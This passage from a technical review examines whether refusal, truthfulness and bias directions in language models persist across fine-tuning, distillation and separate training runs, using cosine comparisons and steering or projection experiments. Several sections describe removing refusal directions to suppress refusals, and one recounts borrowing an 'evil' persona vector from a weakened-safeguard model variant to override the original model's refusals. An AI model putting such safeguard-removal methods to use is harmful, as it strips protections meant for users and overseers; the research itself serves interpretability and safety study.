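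If c is the bootstrap cosine, the reliability is roughly 2 − 1/c when researchers compare resamples with one another, and 2 − 1/c² when they compare each resample with the full-sample direction:

| Bootstrap cosine | Reliability, resamples compared with one another | Reliability, resamples compared with the full sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
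| 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.02 |

The directions in Qwen's early layers might therefore be moderately reliable or close to pure noise, depending on which comparison the published values describe. Noise would be unsurprising if the activations came from the end of the prompt, because early layers may not yet have moved much information about the request to the final tokens.

Noise could also help explain why Qwen's directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO become more similar in the middle layers. If the estimates become more reliable with depth, the measured cosine would rise even if the true cosine stayed the same. Noise is a weaker explanation for why the reasoning versions have a distinct direction, because they also have one in Llama and Gemma, where every bootstrap cosine was above 0.9.

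### Layers, tokens and templates that don't match

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can change the layer and token position at which researchers find the refusal direction. If researchers choose the layer and position separately for each model, they may be measuring the cosine similarity between vectors from different stages of processing.

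Taking one vector from a poorly matched layer can be enough to hide its similarity to others. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) computed vectors from several benchmarks in Gemma-3 12B, choosing the layer for each one separately. Three vectors had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another. A fourth, from layer 3, aligned with none of them, although it still changed the model's behaviour on one of the other benchmarks. A mismatch in depth doesn't always lower the cosine this much. In the same model, vectors for three kinds of hint came from layers between 12 and 41 and still had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82.

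A layer mismatch matters more when the direction changes quickly from layer to layer. *Refusal Structure Across Models*, a set of personal research notes, reports that refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are nearly identical from about layer 15 onwards, while those in the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model rapidly lose similarity between layers. In the larger model, the directions that most affected refusals came from layers 8 to 11, before the stable stretch. Choosing layers by their effect on refusals may therefore favour the part of the network where a shift of one or two layers matters most.

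Researchers can solve much of this problem by computing a direction at every layer of both models and taking the cosine for every pair of layers. This gives a grid of 1,024 values for two 32-layer models at one token position. If the concept has moved to a later layer in the descendant, the high values lie to one side of the diagonal. If the grid has no high values, a change in depth can't explain the low cosine. Taking the highest of 1,024 values raises the chance level only to about 0.05, but the control concepts need grids too, because the search also raises their best values.

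Refusal directions for two languages can have a low cosine at one layer even when the model has a related signal at another. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), the refusal direction from Bashkir prompts had a cosine of about −0.01 with the English direction at layer 30, which the researchers had chosen for English. A comparison across all layers and positions showed that the Bashkir signal peaked at about layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at about 20 to 25. This comparison doesn't show that the model uses the Bashkir signal in the same way as the English one, because the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on refusals of English requests.

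Even strongly aligned directions are more similar at some layers than at others. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the similarity between one language's refusal direction and other languages' difference vectors peaks at around layers 15 to 19.

*SHIFT* (2026) compared two distilled versions of the image generator Flux.1 layer by layer, measuring the cosine between their directions for nudity. Over 19 blocks, the average was 0.709 and the lowest value 0.537, compared with 0.251 for a different concept. The first and last blocks stood out in both comparisons, so the directions there partly reflected something other than nudity. Measuring only one of those blocks would have given a poor estimate of how similar the two models were.

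A template mismatch requires a different check, because base models are often given plain text while their descendants are given a chat template. Researchers can extract a direction from each model in each format, for four in total. Suppose the base model's plain-text direction has a cosine of 0.70 with the instruct model's plain-text direction, but only 0.35 with the instruct model's template direction. If the instruct model's two directions have a cosine of 0.50 with each other, the change of format could account for the whole drop, since 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35. The base model's template direction is harder to interpret, because the model may have had little or no training on the control tokens.

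### A rotation of the whole space

If fine-tuning had rotated the whole representation space, control concepts would also have low cosines between the original and fine-tuned models. Truthfulness, one such control, does not have low cosines in the Llama family. Where the controls do have low cosines, researchers can estimate the rotation and undo it.

The standard method is orthogonal Procrustes alignment. Researchers run both models on the same n texts and subtract each model's average activation. This gives two matrices with n rows and d columns, X for the descendant and Y for the base model. They then look for the rotation R (possibly with a reflection) that brings the rows of X as close as possible to those of Y:

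minimise ‖XR − Y‖² subject to RᵀR = I

*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which uses the method to match activations in different languages, gives the best R as UVᵀ. Here U and V are rotations from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, and Σ is diagonal.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that the base model's refusal direction is (1, 0) and the descendant's is (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. If every neutral text that has activation (x, y) in the base model has activation (−y, x) in the descendant, the whole space has rotated by 90 degrees. The fitted R reverses this rotation, and the cosine becomes 1.

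*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes that this kind of map preserves all distances and angles within a model, but requires spaces of equal dimension and matching examples in both. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) matched items between language models trained separately on different languages. The correct match ranked first 0.2% of the time without alignment and 88.7% of the time after a single rotation. More flexible maps reconstructed the activations more accurately but found fewer correct matches. They are also less suited to comparing refusal directions, because they can change the angles between concepts and so hide the change that researchers want to measure.

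Researchers should fit the rotation on neutral text that has nothing to do with harm or refusal. Any vector can be rotated onto any other of the same length, so a rotation fitted on harmful and harmless requests will partly line up the two refusal directions whether or not they correspond. Before applying the rotation to control concepts and refusal, researchers should check that it brings activations closer together on neutral texts that weren't used to fit it. *Double Trouble* (2026) uses a similar design to compare language models, fitting the rotation on one set of English words and measuring the remaining disagreement on other concepts.

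Aligning the models with too few texts gives a worse result than not aligning them. With 500 texts and 4,096 dimensions, the centred activations span at most 499 dimensions. The calculation still returns a complete rotation, but its effect on the other 3,597 dimensions is arbitrary. Suppose fine-tuning rotated nothing, and the refusal directions have a cosine of 0.9 and are spread evenly over all dimensions. Only about 12% of their squared length then lies in the dimensions the activations span, and the cosine after alignment falls to about 0.11. A researcher could conclude from this that refusal had changed even after allowing for rotation.

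Testing the rotation on held-out texts can reveal the mistake. The fit on the original texts can't, because a few hundred points in a space of thousands of dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular to one another, and one such set can be rotated almost exactly onto another even if the two are unrelated. More data helps prevent the mistake, and tens of thousands of rows are easy to collect because every token in a document supplies one. Another safeguard for fine-tuned models is to add a multiple of the identity matrix to XᵀY before solving, which leaves dimensions without data roughly where they were.

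Even with a large sample, the map may be poorly estimated along the refusal direction. The fit gives most weight to directions along which activations vary a lot, and in OLMo-3's instruct model the refusal direction was in the lowest tenth by variance. A comparison with control concepts of similarly low variance would show whether this is a problem.

Ordinary fine-tuning may rarely cause a large rotation. *CERSA* (2026) compared the weights of ViT-Large, a vision model, before and after training on a set of small images, and found that the main subspace of the weight matrices hardly moved. This evidence is indirect because it concerns a vision model's weights rather than a language model's activations.

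### Refusal in several dimensions

If refusal takes up several dimensions, two sound estimates of its direction can differ within a single model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT for 11 categories of request that a model might refuse, rightly or wrongly. The categories included crime, hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that assume the model has a body. The cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

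Directions computed from different samples of the same category had average cosines of about 0.97 to 0.99. The smallest categories had only 47 or 48 requests, from which the researchers repeatedly drew 32, so any two samples shared at least 16. This overlap makes the directions look somewhat more stable than they are, but it can't explain the much lower cosines between categories.

Even cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 may overstate how much the categories have in common. For 10 of the 11 categories, the researchers subtracted activations on the same pool of harmless prompts. This could give a cosine of 0.5 even between unrelated categories, just as subtracting the base model's vector can for two sibling models.

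Despite these differences, adding any of the 11 directions strongly enough made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests, and nearly as many harmless ones. The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. The direction from requests that treat the model as human always produced refusals about the model's limitations, while 88% of the refusals from the crime direction cited safety or ethics. Removing the main safety direction largely stopped refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

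A low cosine between a base model and its descendant could therefore mean that the usual kind of refusal has changed. LLaMA 1 and Vicuna refuse in different styles, so their directions could differ as much as the directions for two categories do within Gemma, even if both models had the same set of refusal directions. To test this, researchers would compute a direction for each category in both models and compare the two models' directions for the same category.

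Son and colleagues tested whether knowledge refusals and safety refusals differ within one model. They randomly swapped the labels "knowledge" and "safety" within each matched group of prompts and recomputed the cosine between the two refusal directions. Repeating this many times shows what cosine to expect if the distinction made no difference, which is a better reference for the measured cosine than 1.

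Low similarity can also come from the extraction method. In informal experiments posted on a research forum, difference-in-means directions and directions from trained classifiers mostly agreed well, but in some cases their cosine fell to 0.3. The author took this as evidence that refusal has several dimensions, but the two methods can disagree even when it has only one. If both groups of activations have the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier points along Σ⁻¹r, where r is the difference in means. With r = (2, 1) and standard deviations of 4 and 1, the classifier's direction is (0.125, 1), which has a cosine of 0.55 with r. The forum author also found that classifiers trained from different random starts disagreed, and attributed this largely to the dataset, which had about 120 examples, mostly on cybersecurity.

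When refusal does have several dimensions, comparing whole subspaces makes more sense. Researchers compute several refusal directions in each model, for instance one per category, and find a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans them. If these are the columns of V_A in one model and V_B in the other, the singular values of V_AᵀV_B are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) interprets an angle near 0 as a direction that both subspaces contain, and an angle near 90 degrees as a direction in one subspace that is nearly absent from the other. The two subspaces can have different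 dimensions, as the derivation in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) shows, so a base model with two refusal dimensions can be compared with an instruct model that has five.

Suppose the base model's refusal subspace is spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the descendant's by (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). The singular values are 1 and 0.6, so the two subspaces share one dimension and the other has rotated by about 53 degrees. If the usual prompts gave the direction (1, 0, 0) in the base model and (0, 1, 0) in the descendant, the ordinary cosine between those directions would be 0.

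Larger subspaces overlap more by chance. For two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the largest cosine of the principal angles is about 0.10, while the cosine between two random single directions typically has a size of about 0.016. Subspaces of the same dimension for control concepts again give a stricter baseline than random ones. The later dimensions also tend to be noisy, so before interpreting the angles between models, researchers should split the prompts in half and compute the principal angles between the two resulting subspaces within each model.

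*RefusalGuard* (2026) measures both how far the refusal subspace rotates during fine-tuning and how strongly harmful prompts activate the original subspace afterwards. If the subspace stays in place but harmful prompts activate it less, a single difference-in-means vector can still rotate substantially, because the components that weakened least now make up a larger share of the vector.

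## Whether a direction from one version works in another

To find out whether a refusal direction from one version of a model still affects refusals in another, researchers have to put the first version's direction into the second and see whether the second version's answers change. Cosine similarity can't show this, even when the comparison is well controlled.

### Why separating prompts isn't enough

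In the toy model, r = (2, 1, 2) is the difference between the harmful mean, (4, 2, 3), and the harmless mean, (2, 1, 1). Suppose that whether the model refuses depends only on the dot product of the activation with (1, 0, −1), which is 1 for both means. Harmful and harmless activations separate clearly along r, but adding any multiple of r to an activation doesn't change whether the model refuses.

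Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, report a harmfulness direction that was consistent across models but mostly tracked an irrelevant feature, how a request ended. They computed the direction at the last token of the request, where Zhao and colleagues had located harmfulness, in models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of the runs, the identity of that token explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the prompts' positions along the direction, probably because 84% of the harmful requests used to compute it ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The prompts' positions typically had correlations of about 0.99 between models from different runs.

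Two interventions test whether a direction v affects behaviour. Addition pushes the activation h along the direction with strength α, and projection removes whatever the activation already has along it:

addition: h′ = h + αv

projection: h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1. Addition shows whether the direction can produce a behaviour, and projection shows whether the behaviour depends on it.

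Both tests need controls. The target model's own direction shows how large an effect is possible, and a random direction of the same length shows what any disturbance would do. The results are easiest to compare as a transfer score:

transfer score = (change from the borrowed direction) / (change from the target's own direction)

A score of 1 means that the borrowed direction works as well as the target's own, and 0 means that it does nothing.

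A random direction can be too weak a control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task. In Llama, the intended vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, while four other directions of the same length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085.

In Qwen, the intended vector had a larger effect (0.544) than a random vector (0.175), but a smaller one than three structured control vectors (0.612 to 0.665). If *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* had used only the random control, the intended vector would have looked specific in both models.

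*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses a stricter test, comparing each direction with three controls of the same length: a random direction, one perpendicular to the real direction, and one from the wrong layer or the wrong source model. The direction's effect counts as specific only if each control produces less than half of it.

### Truthfulness and refusal in the same models

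Du and colleagues ran interventions for both truthfulness and refusal. For truthfulness, they added a direction to the activations or subtracted it, and measured how far this moved the model's answers. Let m be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over a set of false statements. The score is

effect = (m after − m before) / (1 − m before)

If m rises from −0.8 to 0.64, the effect is 1.44/1.8, or 0.8, so the direction moved the answers 80% of the way to complete certainty in "TRUE". A matching formula applies to true statements.

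The base model's truthfulness direction transferred almost without loss. In 17 of 18 comparisons across Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the Tulu model and Mistral's instruct model, it was at least as strong as the target model's own direction. Du and colleagues didn't test random directions, but general disruption is unlikely to explain the effect, because the same vector moved answers towards "TRUE" when added and towards "FALSE" when subtracted.

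To test refusal, they used 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, and identified refusals by their opening phrases, as Kissane and colleagues did. They added directions on the harmless prompts and projected them out on the harmful ones. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused.

| Target model | Source of the borrowed direction | Harmless: no change | Own added | Borrowed added | Harmful: no change | Own removed | Borrowed removed |
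|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tulu model | 0 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 1 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Base | 0 | 100 | 8 | 98 | 1 | 95 |
| Tulu model | Base | 1 | 100 | 85 | 99 | 79 | 99 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Base | 3 | 68 | 27 | 85 | 4 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B instruct | Base | 2 | 75 | 9 | 98 | 0 | 87 |

The base model's direction transfers poorly to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scoring only 0.08 for addition and 0.03 for projection. The Tulu model's direction scores 0.98 and 0.64, although the two models were fine-tuned separately from the same base. The similarity between their directions must therefore come from similar training, or from features of the base model that its own difference-in-means direction largely fails to capture.

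The base direction's failure in the instruct model doesn't show that post-training replaced a working refusal mechanism, because Du and colleagues hadn't found a direction that the base model's own refusals depended on. Adding the direction made the base model refuse 59% of harmless prompts, but removing it lowered refusals of harmful prompts only from 21% to 17%, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 prompts.

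The Tulu model is the exception Du and colleagues discuss. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless prompts, more than in the base model. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning left this model prone to refuse, and that preference optimisation may have reduced the tendency in the instruct model. But without an intervention, the Tulu model refused only 1% of harmless prompts. The instruct model also wasn't trained from it, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of preference optimisation. Adding a control vector of the same length would show whether the Tulu model responds to the base direction in particular or to any vector that large. The projection test can't settle this, because removing even the model's own direction left it refusing 79% of harmful prompts.

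### Why addition and projection can disagree

Suppose a direction b taken from one version has cosine similarity c with the target version's own direction r. Adding b moves the target's activation along r by |b| × c, so the effect depends on the length of b as well as the cosine. Projecting b out of the activations shrinks the gap between harmful and harmless activations along r by a fraction c², regardless of b's length.

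With a cosine of 0.3, projection removes only 9% of the gap. Adding b could still have 90% of the effect of adding r if b were three times as long as r. A direction with a low cosine is therefore very likely to fail the projection test when refusal depends on r alone, but it may pass the addition test.

Qwen shows the opposite pattern, with a transfer score of 0.37 for addition but 0.89 for projection. Removing the base direction from the instruct model had nearly the full effect of removing the instruct model's own. Du and colleagues conclude that the base directions of Qwen and Gemma can't successfully change the instruct models' behaviour. That fits Gemma, which scores 0.10 for addition and 0.11 for projection, but not the projection result in Qwen.

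A base direction with a cosine of 0.9 and a vector 40% as long would give roughly these figures, since 0.4 × 0.9 is 0.36 and 0.9² is 0.81. Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length, so a shorter base vector would have had less effect. This is only a rough match, because refusal rates don't rise in proportion to a shift in activations, and no one has published a cosine to check it against. This explanation is consistent with Kissane and colleagues' finding that Qwen's base model already has a refusal mechanism.

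The projection test in Qwen also lacks a random-direction control, but this is probably a minor problem. When Chang and colleagues removed random directions from three 1-billion-parameter models, the refusal rate on plainly harmful requests changed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

Du and colleagues also say that refusal directions transfer backward, from post-trained models to base models. All the refusal tests in their tables run forward or between sibling models, so the evidence for backward transfer comes from Kissane and colleagues.

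### Reasoning models and fine-tuned variants

After a model is distilled on reasoning, a distinction can remain readable in its activations even though the usual intervention no longer works. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar studied cognitive biases such as ignoring base rates. They wrote 470 questions covering 11 kinds of bias and recorded how often models gave the biased answer. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, OLMo-3 Instruct models with their reasoning versions, and Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on and off.

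Liu and Sreedhar's steering result comes from the Llama pair. They added a direction from a linear classifier, using questions from the three categories where the models were most vulnerable. In the instruct model, changing the strength from +5 to −5 steadily raised the share of biased answers from 31% to 69%, with no incoherent output. In the distilled model, they tried four layers and found only small changes with no consistent trend. At layer 31, for example, the share varied by 5 percentage points over the full range of strengths.

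The distilled model gave biased answers on 25.5% of all 470 questions, compared with 33.2% for the instruct model, so it did have biased answers to change. The bias distinction also remained linearly readable from the distilled model's activations, so a classifier alone would have suggested that the representation was still there.

This result doesn't establish that the instruct model's vector stopped working. Liu and Sreedhar describe applying "the same protocol" to the distilled model, which could mean either reusing the instruct model's vector or fitting a new one. If they fitted a new one, the result would show that the distilled model is hard to steer even with its own direction, not that transfer failed.

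The strength of the intervention may also matter. Adding five units along a direction is a large change if activations normally vary by two units along it, and a small one if they vary by fifty. Liu and Sreedhar note that calibrating the strength for each model might work. The distilled model also writes a reasoning trace before it answers, and the trace can determine the outcome after the point where they read the direction.

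Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, found successful transfer the other way, from a fine-tuned model to its starting checkpoint. They study persona vectors, which are difference-in-means directions between answers that express a character trait and answers that don't. They couldn't compute one for "evil" in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples. A public fine-tuned variant with weaker safeguards did write them, so the researchers computed the direction in the variant and added it to the original model.

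The original model's answers then had an average "evil" score of 61.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 44.4. That standard deviation is close to the maximum possible for that average, so most answers must have scored near 0 or 100. The remaining refusals appeared in the reasoning trace, when the model detected where its answer was heading and changed it.

The variant's direction evidently affects the original model's behaviour, even though the original model never produced the examples needed to find that direction. Zeng and colleagues avoid claiming that they found the model's own representation of harmfulness. They did not use random vectors of the same length as controls, and they had no direction from the original model to compare with the borrowed one.

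The two results are compatible. The gpt-oss variant was derived directly from the model its vector was applied to, while the two Llama models share a parent but were each trained extensively and separately. The studies also used different vector strengths and tested different behaviours, so the difference in results doesn't show that reasoning training prevents transfer.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tests backward transfer with better controls, though again for bias rather than refusal. The researchers subtracted the average activation of Llama-3.1-8B from that of a supervised fine-tuned version, using prompts without any biasing cue. They added the resulting vector to the base model and measured how often its answers followed such cues on 120 separate test items. However, 45 of these items had the same uncued prompt as an item used to compute the vector, so the separation was incomplete.

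The rate rose from 18% to 87% or 88%, depending on the layer, while a random vector of the same expected length left it at 17% or 18%. So the base model's later layers could turn this shift into the behaviour before any fine-tuning.

The same experiment tested a second vector, computed entirely from the base model as the change in activations when eight ordinary turns of dialogue preceded the prompt. Its cosine similarity with the fine-tuning vector was 0.64 at one layer and 0.72 at another. Adding it raised the rate to 53% and 62% respectively, producing 51% and 63% of the fine-tuning vector's effect. The second vector worked better at the layer where the similarity was higher, but two layers are too few to establish a relationship.

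### Models that differ only in their random seeds

In comparisons of released models, the effect of shared ancestry is hard to separate from the effects of different data and training methods. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by using base models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 datasets, with three models per dataset that differed only in random seed. They gave all of these 1-billion-parameter models the same post-training, including safety data. For the main dataset, they post-trained each of the three base models with four different seeds, which gave twelve models to compare. Models with the same base differed only in the order of their post-training examples.

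At a fixed layer and token, the siblings' refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.947. Refusal directions from different pretraining runs had an average cosine similarity of −0.021, and none exceeded 0.046 in absolute value. The same data and safety training therefore don't give two models comparable axes, as expected from the symmetry argument.

The researchers then took directions found in other models and removed them from each of the twelve models. They measured how much refusals of plainly harmful requests fell, relative to the fall from removing the model's own direction. When a direction came from another pretraining run, they also fitted a rotation between the two models' activations.

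| Direction removed | Average transfer score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling's direction | 1.01 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Direction from another pretraining run | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| The same direction after rotation | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.20 |
| The same direction after a rotation fitted on mismatched prompts | 0.04 | −0.12 to 0.29 |
| Random direction (three models only) | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 |

Between siblings, directions with a high cosine transferred almost fully. After rotation, however, cosine predicted transfer poorly. In three models from the second pretraining run, rotated directions had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the target's closest candidate direction, but their transfer scores were 0.90 to 1.20. In three models from the first run, cosines were above 0.9, but transfer scores were only 0.59 to 0.79.

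A ceiling effect could explain why the directions with cosines near 0.5 did so well. If removing most of a model's refusal signal already stops nearly all refusals, a partly aligned direction can stop as many as the model's own direction. A ceiling effect doesn't explain why better-aligned directions did worse.

The way Chang and colleagues fitted the rotation may partly explain this. About half of the paired activations came from chat template tokens, which are identical in every prompt. When the researchers left those tokens out, the cosines for the first run's models fell from 0.92–0.96 to 0.12–0.30. The high cosines may therefore depend on what the models share at template tokens, and only some of that may affect refusal. Chang and colleagues conclude that a rotation can carry a working direction between runs, but that this doesn't prove the direction is the target's own.

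They also tested whether a prompt's position along the refusal direction affects how often a model refuses that prompt. They took two models from different pretraining runs and scaled the positions in each model by their usual spread. For each of 3,212 disguised harmful requests, they then moved the first model's activation along that model's own refusal direction to the position the request had in the second model. Because they used the first model's own direction, the two models didn't need shared axes.

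The two models' refusal rates across requests initially correlated at 0.80 to 0.84, compared with about 0.98 between siblings. Moving the activations along the direction raised the correlations to between 0.89 and 0.90, which closed 48% of the gap to the sibling level. Assigning the positions to the wrong requests made the models' refusal rates less similar. Position along this one direction therefore accounts for about half of the difference between the two runs' refusal patterns.

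The result depended heavily on where the researchers intervened. The figures above come from layer 13 at the last token of the prompt. The same procedure at layer 11, one token earlier, closed only 3% of the difference on average. A failed intervention may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong layer or token.

### Transfer without a common ancestor

Directions can work even across separately developed model families if researchers first map them from one model's activation space to the other's. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, do this with 300 ordinary prompts as landmarks. They describe a direction by its cosine with each landmark's activation, which gives 300 numbers that are roughly comparable across models. They average these numbers over several source models, then build a direction in the target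 model as a weighted sum of the target's landmark activations.

Adding the rebuilt refusal direction raised refusal rates by up to 46 percentage points. In the shared coordinates, directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, but 0.19 between Gemma and the other four.

Transfer after mapping shows that models in these families have corresponding directions. It is not evidence of inheritance, because the families have no common base and similar training data could produce the correspondence. Transfer without a map is more informative about descent because it also requires the two models to have kept the same axes. In the seed experiment, it worked between siblings and failed completely between models from different pretraining runs.

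### Reading cosine and transfer together

Cosine similarity can be a poor guide to transfer because it depends on every component of a direction, while transfer depends only on the components that affect behaviour. Suppose refusal depends only on the first coordinate of an activation, and a model's own refusal direction is (0.44, 0.90, 0). The borrowed direction (0, 1, 0) has a cosine of 0.90 with it but no effect on refusal. The borrowed direction (0.44, 0, 0.90) has a cosine of only 0.19 but works as well as the model's own.

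| | The borrowed direction works | The borrowed direction fails |
|---|---|---|
| **High cosine** | The direction and its effect on behaviour both persisted. Control concepts must show whether this is specific to refusal. | The directions mostly share components that don't affect behaviour, or the intervention was too weak. The target's own direction must work in the same test. |
| **Low cosine** | The directions share a small component that matters, or different directions lead to the same behaviour. The full representation need not have persisted. | The target doesn't rely on the direction as measured. The concept may still exist along another direction, at another layer or in rotated axes. |

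The truthfulness direction in the Llama family is the clearest example of a direction that had high cosine similarity between versions and also transferred successfully. The sibling models in the seed experiment showed the same pattern, but their training differed so little that most of their directions would probably transfer. A similar result between a base model and its instruct model would be stronger evidence that the refusal direction in particular had persisted.

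None of these studies clearly shows a direction failing to transfer despite a high cosine. The closest case is the set of rotated directions, which had cosines above 0.9 but transfer scores as low as 0.59, a partial success. Liu and Sreedhar's result could be another case, but they don't report the cosine between the two models' bias directions.

The base model's refusal direction has a very low cosine with the Tulu model's, yet adding it to the Tulu model produces an 85% refusal rate. This doesn't establish that the Tulu model inherited the direction, because adding quite different directions can make the same model refuse, as the 11 refusal directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT showed. Successful projection would be better evidence of a shared mechanism.

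In the seed experiment, directions from different pretraining runs had cosines near zero and no effect on each other's models, yet most of them worked well after a rotation, so low cosine and failed transfer don't prove that a direction was replaced. In the Llama family, a rotation of the whole space is unlikely because the truthfulness direction is stable. However, the base model's refusal direction came from a different token position, and removing it barely changed the base model's own refusals. Du and colleagues' result therefore supports the conclusion that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct doesn't rely on the direction they measured in its base model, but it doesn't show that the base model lacked a direction the instruct model could have inherited.
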